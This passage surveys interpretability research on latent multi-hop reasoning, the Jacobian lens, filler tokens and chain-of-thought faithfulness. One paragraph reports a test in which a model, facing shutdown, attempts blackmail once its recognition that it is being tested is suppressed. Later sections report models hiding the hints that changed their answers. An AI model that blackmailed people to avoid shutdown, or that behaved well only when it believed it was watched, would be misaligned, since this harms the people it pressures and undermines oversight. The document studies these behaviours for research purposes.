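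*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The researchers found that models identify the unstated person or place in the early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. The lookup can fail if the model has already passed the layers that store the second fact by the time it needs them. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the model a second chance at the lookup. In up to 66 per cent of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one of many possible substitutions produced the right answer. This doesn't make the method a reliable repair, but it suggests that the models often had the knowledge and too few layers left to retrieve it.

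In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no model could have seen the combined answer before. When the two facts needed for an answer had appeared in separate documents, the models did no better than chance unless they wrote out the middle step. They could combine the facts without writing that step if both had appeared in the same document or in the prompt. A later version of the paper reported that models could also combine one invented fact with one they already knew from pre-training. The failure therefore seems to depend on how a model learned the facts, rather than on a general inability to take two steps internally.

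More recent models do better. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, tested models on combinations of real facts that are unlikely to occur together in training text. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got about 60 per cent of the two-step questions and about a third of the three-step questions right. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10 per cent of the two-step questions right. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the best systems would probably score higher now.

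Balesni et al. and Greenblatt relied on outputs alone. Their work shows that outputs can reveal whether a model combines facts, if the researcher knows, or can reasonably guess, that the combined answer wasn't in the training text. But outputs can't show what the model represents between the prompt and the answer, or what would happen if that representation changed.

### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey and colleagues needed a transcoder with 30 million features to find "Texas". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes much less compute, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Researchers use the lens to find directions in the activations that make the model more likely to write a particular token, immediately or later.

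The tool takes its name from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 ordinary text passages:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

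They then multiply by the unembedding matrix W, which converts a final vector into token scores. Each row of W × J(ℓ) is a J-lens vector, a direction that belongs to one token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts describes what an activation tends to make the model write, whereas a Jacobian from a single prompt would mostly describe how the model uses the activation in that prompt.

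Two older tools work in a similar way. The logit lens skips J and applies W directly to the middle layers, as if those layers used the same coordinates as the last layer. The tuned lens trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output. In one comparison, the model had to reach the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

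The tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the Jacobian lens did, but it was a poorer guide to how the model computed that output. At every depth, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. But when Gurnee and colleagues deleted the direction that each lens assigned to the middle step of a question, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much.

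### The J-space and its layers

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in the residual stream, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. To pick out something more specific, the researchers define the J-space as the set of points that a small number of J-lens vectors can produce:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no aᵢ below zero

They usually set k at 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are active above chance at a typical position. Any activation then splits into its nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

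Twenty-five vectors amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas. After a model has read only the word "shark", for example, the list includes "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across all the relevant layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's actual depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the lens gives mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it shows concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next token.

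The lens could be failing in the early layers, so the researchers looked for the same boundary without it. They gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, they were close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply between the two as the proportions changed. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the lens could still be missing content in the early layers.

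### Swapping the middle step

The main experiments exchange one concept for another. For example, when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", the researchers measure how far the activation extends along the J-lens vectors for the two words, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Making this swap at every token position changes the model's answer from "8" to "6".

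Across 50 two-step questions, swapping a concept for a randomly chosen one of the same type produced the answer matching the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

J-lens vectors are by definition directions that influence what the model writes, so changing them can be expected to change the output. Adding the vector for "ant" made the model write the number of legs an ant has, rather than the word "ant". This requires a later part of the network to look up a fact about the new animal.

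To test whether swapping the animal worked only because the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared where in the network each swap took effect. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the number, so the model uses the animal before it has worked out the answer.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For each middle step, they averaged the activations from many prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. This gave a representation of the concept that didn't depend on the lens. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. They then ran the swap on 90 questions, using different parts of the representation.

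| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

So most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside it accounts for most of the concept's effect on the answers to these questions. The last row suggests that even the part outside acts mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

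Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the same number can be substituted at different steps of a calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, these numbers reached the top of the lens's list in that order, at successively deeper layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model applied the remaining operations to the inserted number. If 63 had only nudged the model towards particular answers, it should have had the same effect in both places.

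The experiments also include one case of planning, a single couplet. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and swapping it for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new rhyme, as backward planning requires.

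### One concept in several questions

If the model uses a general representation of a country, the same swap should change its answers to different questions about that country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. Anthropic argues in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that a single edit could not have changed all the answers if the model stored the country separately for each type of question.

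That is persuasive for countries, where the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials. It worked less often for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials with number words. Across all four categories it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap tended to fail where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

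### Suppressing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out what the J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers, while Sonnet 4.5 worked on various tasks. They left in the directions for the ten tokens that the unmodified model was most likely to write next, to avoid deleting its answer.

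The unmodified model answered the two-step questions correctly almost every time. Suppressing the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, the altered model stayed fluent, and its predictions changed far less at most positions. Where they did change, the original prediction had often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model gave a plausible but more generic continuation.

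The pattern across 14 tasks was similar, but the results did not divide neatly between reasoning and routine tasks. Suppression barely affected performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a passage. It reduced performance on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and open trivia questions to well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

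Translation and trivia don't obviously require more steps than a hard multiple-choice question. The tasks that held up under suppression mostly let the model choose among options or copy from the text, while the tasks that got worse required it to produce words it hadn't been given. Suppression could harm performance on the second group partly by removing words the model needs a few tokens later, since only the most likely next tokens are exempt. The swaps are therefore better evidence about middle steps than the general suppression is.

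On a set of school mathematics problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which points more specifically to reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes down a step, it doesn't have to hold that step internally. In the token-level decision process, a written step becomes part of the state, so later forward passes can use it even if the activations that produced it are gone.

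In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that a forward pass can't loop back to an earlier layer. The layers carry out steps one after another, as the arithmetic example shows, but the model can continue for longer only by producing tokens and processing them again. This limit fits Biran and colleagues' finding that a second lookup can come too late.

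Dehaene and Naccache also describe a preliminary experiment that grew out of their exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors. The model received word sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" at the start and "river" at the end. Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's ability to supply the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If this result holds up, the J-space also helps connect information across intervening words, even when the task involves no chain of facts.

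### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and its success in reading and swapping concepts falls sharply as words get longer. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that learns a direction for a whole word from the activations just before the model would write it. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But the variant needs a word list in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer.

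The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing that the model has connected the legs to the spider. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. When the researchers drew an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through the part that these vectors did not capture. They describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever structure the model uses.

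Independent confirmation matters here because Anthropic developed both the method and the main models. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can at least test the method outside Anthropic's models. Gurnee and colleagues also cite some earlier support from Li and others, who used the logit lens to find the middle step of two-step questions and redirected the answers by changing that step. The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache is a weaker check because Anthropic invited it and the two discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress.

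### Effects that the probabilities do not reveal

A defender of the token-level description might answer that a reader can guess without a lens that the model represents a spider. The question clearly takes two steps, so the reader can also predict that a model that represented the animal as an ant would output "6". For this question, a sensible guess about the mechanism predicts the result of the swap, even though the policy π doesn't contain that result.

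In the sum above, replacing the 17 or the 4 had almost no effect on the answer, but replacing their total changed it. The model apparently does its first addition outside the J-space. The probability of "49" doesn't show that the two additions work differently.

The researchers found a similar split with language. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model's answer was French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in all these tasks, so a probe would not have revealed the difference either. The results were similar across eight passages.

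A model that continues a text with lines of even width has to keep track of how many characters each line has. While the model did this, no number appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The unmodified policy represents all these outputs the same way, as probable tokens after a given text, so it doesn't show which ones an edit will change.

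Such hidden dependence can also matter for safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The researchers compared these runs only with those of the unmodified model, so some of the change could have come from the intervention itself rather than from the loss of these particular concepts. But a developer who saw only the unmodified model's runs would not have known that its good behaviour depended even partly on recognising the test.

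Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters when the model has to pass a concept to whatever operation the current question requires, and that well-practised tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell which kind of task a new one will be without running the swap.

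## Experiments that add computation without adding information

When a model has to answer a question immediately, it must do any intermediate steps in its forward passes over the question, without writing them down. Researchers can give it more computation by placing meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. For example, in *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put ten dots after the question.

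The dots, which researchers call filler tokens or pause tokens, are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the answer. If the model still gets more answers right with the dots than without them, the cause must be something the network does differently when they are present.

A fixed, meaningless filler text contains no information about a model's task. But the model may still have to work out what the question implies, as with the prime factors of 8,051, and each extra token gives it another position at which to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* argued that filler ought to be useless or harmful because it adds no information, but this argument leaves out the added computation.

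### How many steps fit into a forward pass

A forward pass can't loop back to an earlier layer, so when each step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it answers.

Written reasoning lifts this limit, because each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can.

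Filler doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps, because the next token is a dot regardless of what the last layer computed. Later positions can use what the network computed at a dot, but only in layers above the one that computed it. A thousand dots therefore add a thousand positions for parallel computation but no extra sequential steps.

Complexity theory makes this precise by classifying the problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as its input grows. The smallest class in the table below is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. The results for written steps come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and the result for filler comes from their later paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with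 Padding* (2025). In the table, n is the input length, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of n.

| Tokens before the answer | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n written steps | All regular languages, and perhaps more |
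| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading it once. Keeping track of five cups through a long series of swaps is a task of this type. Complexity theorists widely believe that this task lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved that it does. Some results for written steps also assume a slightly modified transformer.

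Li and colleagues trained transformers on the cup problem and three other tasks. The models needed few layers for modular addition, which a network can do in parallel. The cup problem and the other two tasks apparently require long chains of steps. Models that answered these directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers.

Filler can still help with problems that divide into independent parts. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler lets transformers with low-precision arithmetic solve some problems they otherwise couldn't. For example, to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a model could check one combination at each filler position, since no check depends on the result of another. A list of ten numbers would need at most 1,000 positions.

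These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, so they don't show where the limit lies for a real model on an ordinary question. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured that limit on 43 benchmarks while preventing models from writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer half the time, measured by how long people take, has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

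### From special training to ordinary models

Brauer and colleagues recount that in the first tests on commercial models, in 2023, Lanham and others replaced the models' written reasoning with dots and found no benefit.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) instead inserted pause tokens during pre-training, at random places in the text. They ignored the model's predictions wherever the next token was a pause, so the model could learn to use pauses without learning to write them. According to Brauer and colleagues, this method improved results on a range of benchmarks, while introducing pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

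Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on problems like the one about three numbers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The models learned to solve the problems perfectly with filler but failed without it. They learned to use the filler only when their training also included worked solutions with steps that could run in parallel.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt reports that filler tokens help frontier models as their developers released them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer at once, and 51 per cent when a row of counting numbers came before the answer. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

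Filler also helped Gemini 3 Pro answer Greenblatt's questions that combine several facts. His results for the model in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* come from prompts with filler that counted from 1 to 300. Brauer and colleagues report that the model answered 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly with filler and 18 per cent without it.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

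Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested the effect much more widely in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Their tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting numbers, digits of pi, animal names and the repeated word "pause". In the main comparison, each prompt began with ten solved examples containing the same filler. Where they could, the researchers also supplied the word "Answer:" so that the model couldn't write out any reasoning first.

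The table shows accuracy on 1,000 problems per task for seven of the 13 models, with and without filler that counted from 1 to 100. It leaves out the code task because most of the models could already do it almost perfectly.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
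| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B show no significant gain on either task, and DeepSeek and Llama gain only on multiplication. The largest improvement Baherwani and colleagues found in any setting was 13 percentage points. They also found that filler could help a model with a second, hidden arithmetic task.

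Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve far more, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic, but it was probably scored on easier problems. Its provider doesn't let users write the start of its answer, and it wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of attempts despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those attempts. Opus 4.5 also reasoned in words when they let it write its own filler. It appeared to score 67 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 57 to 58 per cent once they prevented this.

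Which filler works best depends on the rest of the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without any examples, random numbers and digits of pi made it less accurate. With ten examples, the same fillers improved its accuracy. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, names of animals reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to zero, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. That change in the kind of reply has nothing to do with having more room to calculate.

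### Whether the model works on the question

Filler might improve accuracy even if the network doesn't use the filler positions to work on the question. It might signal that the model should be careful, or change how later positions divide their attention. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shi and others, who attributed such gains to a shift in the activations of the feed-forward blocks and reproduced the gains by intervening on the model directly.

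A model can't work on a question at filler positions that come before it, because those positions can't attend to later text. For Opus 4.5, "pause" tokens after the question raised accuracy on multiplication from 71.8 to 80.7 per cent, while the same tokens before the question gave 73.4 per cent. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so the model wasn't just following an instruction to use it. These results fit the idea that the model works on the problem at the filler positions. But filler after the question also puts the answer further from the question, and comparing the two placements can't separate these effects.

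In open models, researchers can block attention directly. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B multiply numbers without examples. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent without filler and 60.9 per cent with counting numbers as filler. When they prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. This gain couldn't have come from computation on the problem at those positions. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how attention was spread or the distance between tokens.

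On the code task, filler made of animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. A probe predicted the correct answer from the average activations over the animal names with up to 70 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 20 per cent. The best result was about 55 per cent for Fibonacci numbers and about 57 per cent for prompts without filler. The model therefore had more information about the answer available at the animal names, though the probe result doesn't establish that the model used it.

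The researchers also patched activations from the animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Patching any tested layer up to layer 30 of 94 recovered more than 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy. The effect fell to 40 per cent at layer 60 and disappeared by layer 70. The researchers conclude that the benefit begins in the early layers. However, patching the first layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, because the network then recomputes everything above it. A probe at that layer could not detect any information about the answer. The decline in later layers is more informative, since it suggests that the model has already moved whatever it uses from the filler to later token positions by about layer 70.

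### Decoding the work done at the dots

Brauer and colleagues found more direct evidence that models work on the question. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with a known intermediate result. For each task, the table shows accuracy without filler and the best accuracy they report with it. They gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
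|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet in order all helped by similar amounts, but scrambled numbers and letters helped less. Filler before the question did not help.

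The researchers first examined the model's attention. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer gave up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, while 13 to 18 per cent went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question, so information could pass from the question through the filler to the answer.

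They then applied the logit lens at each filler position. In the task with two facts, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which we could not tell from the wrong answer alone. With a Jacobian lens, the tool researchers used to define the J-space, all three numbers appeared most clearly at the same layers and positions.

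To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took pairs of questions such as "the atomic number of silicon plus 62" and "the atomic number of carbon plus 62". While the model processed one question, they replaced the cache entries for the dots with those from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. That rate is modest, but the other cache entries still came from the original question, and the answer position could attend to them.

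A more precise transplant used questions that shared one of their two facts. The lens showed the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Replacing the cache entries at only those 12 positions moved the other question's answer up 65 places. Replacing all 53 moved it up 70, and replacing the remaining 41 moved it up 12. This is hard to explain as a general effect of extra tokens, because most of the shift came from the positions where the lens had found the number.

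The equations also show how filler differs from written reasoning. Each problem involved a short chain of calculations. Without filler, the intermediate results appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they followed the same layer order but were spread across many positions. When the model wrote out its working, each result appeared just before the token that stated it. Brauer and colleagues offer this only as a visual comparison on one task, but it matches what the theory predicts. Filler seems to make the model more likely to complete a chain that already fits within its layers, rather than allowing a longer one.

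The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracted what was common to all questions and kept the 50 strongest tokens. One such list contained the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np" and "93", which point to boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93. The researchers then tried two other language models as judges, giving them each list but neither the question nor the answer. The better judge included the correct intermediate results in its top two guesses 82 to 94 per cent of the time. Without a judge, the results were among the top two tokens of the relevant type in 35 to 85 per cent of cases.

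The judge's score partly reflects knowledge of chemistry. When the researchers replaced the true numbers in the lists with random ones, the judge still named both numbers in 39 per cent of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28 per cent for Kimi K2, presumably by working them out from the elements' names. The equations contained no such clues, and the judge named their results no more often than the raw list contained them, which was 82 per cent of the time. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results have simple names. A plan or a motive might be much harder to identify this way.

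### What the policy records

The token-level decision process can represent the effect of a meaningless token that makes a good answer more likely. A question followed by dots is a different state from the question alone, and π already gives the probabilities in both. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the value of the average equation problem for DeepSeek V3 is about 0.31 without filler and up to 0.61 with it. The dots can also be actions, when the model writes them itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained in written reasoning, wrote its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts when the researchers asked it to. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39 per cent with dots, compared with 29 per cent without filler.

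A model can learn to copy another model's filler tokens without learning to use them in its computation. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler written by Opus 4.5, and its accuracy improved equally with and without filler. Reinforcement learning also produced no lasting benefit from filler. After that training, the model solved 73.6 per cent of 10,000 multiplication problems with random numbers as filler and 73.2 per cent without filler.

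We also can't tell from the policy why filler helps. Filler raised the probability of the correct answer in both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, but Qwen3-235B gained even when the filler couldn't attend to the question, while DeepSeek V3 stored parts of the calculation in the filler. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by experimenting inside the networks. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache entries for the dots in pairs of equation problems, DeepSeek V3's answer changed in 35 per cent of cases, although every token in the prompt stayed the same.

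## Comparisons of written reasoning with internal computation

DeepSeek V3 had to solve those equations without writing anything down, but most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought. Every written step becomes part of the token-level state, so a defender of the token-level description can argue that the tokens now contain the computation and explain the answer. Many researchers seem to agree. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this view, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

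The argument works only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. A model could instead compute an answer in its activations and then write a plausible justification for it.

### Planting a hint

Nobody has a complete record of a model's internal reasoning to compare with its written reasoning. Researchers therefore add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and others did this in 2023 and found that biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models left the bias out of their explanations.

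Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the design to exam questions in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and let it reason before answering.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a second language model judge whether the written reasoning attributes the switch to the hint. Repeating the hint isn't enough.

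One question asks which mound-building culture lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". With a hint that a professor chose Hohokam, it might write that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. Or it might claim that the Hohokam built the mounds. The second response is unfaithful because the professor's opinion changed the answer and the model doesn't mention it.

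*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and others, 2025) tested models with six types of hint, including a user's opinion and leaked grading code. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those results and repeats the test on 12 open models, several of them current in early 2026. The table shows how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer.

| Measured by | Model | Hints | Acknowledged |
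|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Professor's opinion | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chen and others | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six types | 25% |
| Chen and others | DeepSeek-R1 | Six types | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Six types | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Six types | 89.9% |

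These rates are rough. Models change their answers 1 to 5 per cent of the time even without a hint, so some of the switches probably had other causes. The rates also depend heavily on the type of hint. When a user asked "Are you sure?" in Chua and Evans's tests, hardly any model gave the question as the reason for its new answer. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Still, it is clear that reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary models do, though even the best of them leave some out.

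Young also searched for keywords and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may just reflect that answers are shorter. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

When a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning alone doesn't explain the answer. The model can attend to both the prompt and the reasoning when it answers. Such a case doesn't refute the token-level description, because the state includes the prompt and therefore the hint.

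A hint can affect the answer directly, so that the model gives the hinted answer more or less regardless of what it has written, or it can bias the reasoning, which then leads to the hinted answer. The essay *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* favours the second account, in which hidden information nudges the model's choices as it reasons and the text remains plausible. The text would then be a cause of the answer, but it wouldn't mention that the hint had influenced the reasoning. The standard hint experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, although resampling individual reasoning steps can help.

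*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't call reasoning unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint, since this assumes that a network's computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. That is a reasonable objection to the word "unfaithful". But the text still fails to explain how the answer depended on the professor's opinion, because someone who read only the claim about the Hohokam would not expect the answer to change when that opinion was removed.

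### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints, which are artificial. They asked models plain factual questions in both directions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model wrote that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and often answered no again.

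They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses per question. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent of pairs. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates aren't comparable with those from the hint experiments, which count only cases where the hint changed the answer.

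The wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and its written reasoning might then accurately report how it reached its answer. This can't explain every case, because in a median of 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs, the model cited consistent facts in both answers and changed only its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues still call their evidence for a hidden bias preliminary.

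They also found correct answers that the written steps could not have established. One competition problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The answer was right, but the model must have reached it some other way, perhaps by guessing, and we can't determine how from the text.

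### Steps worked back from a suggested answer

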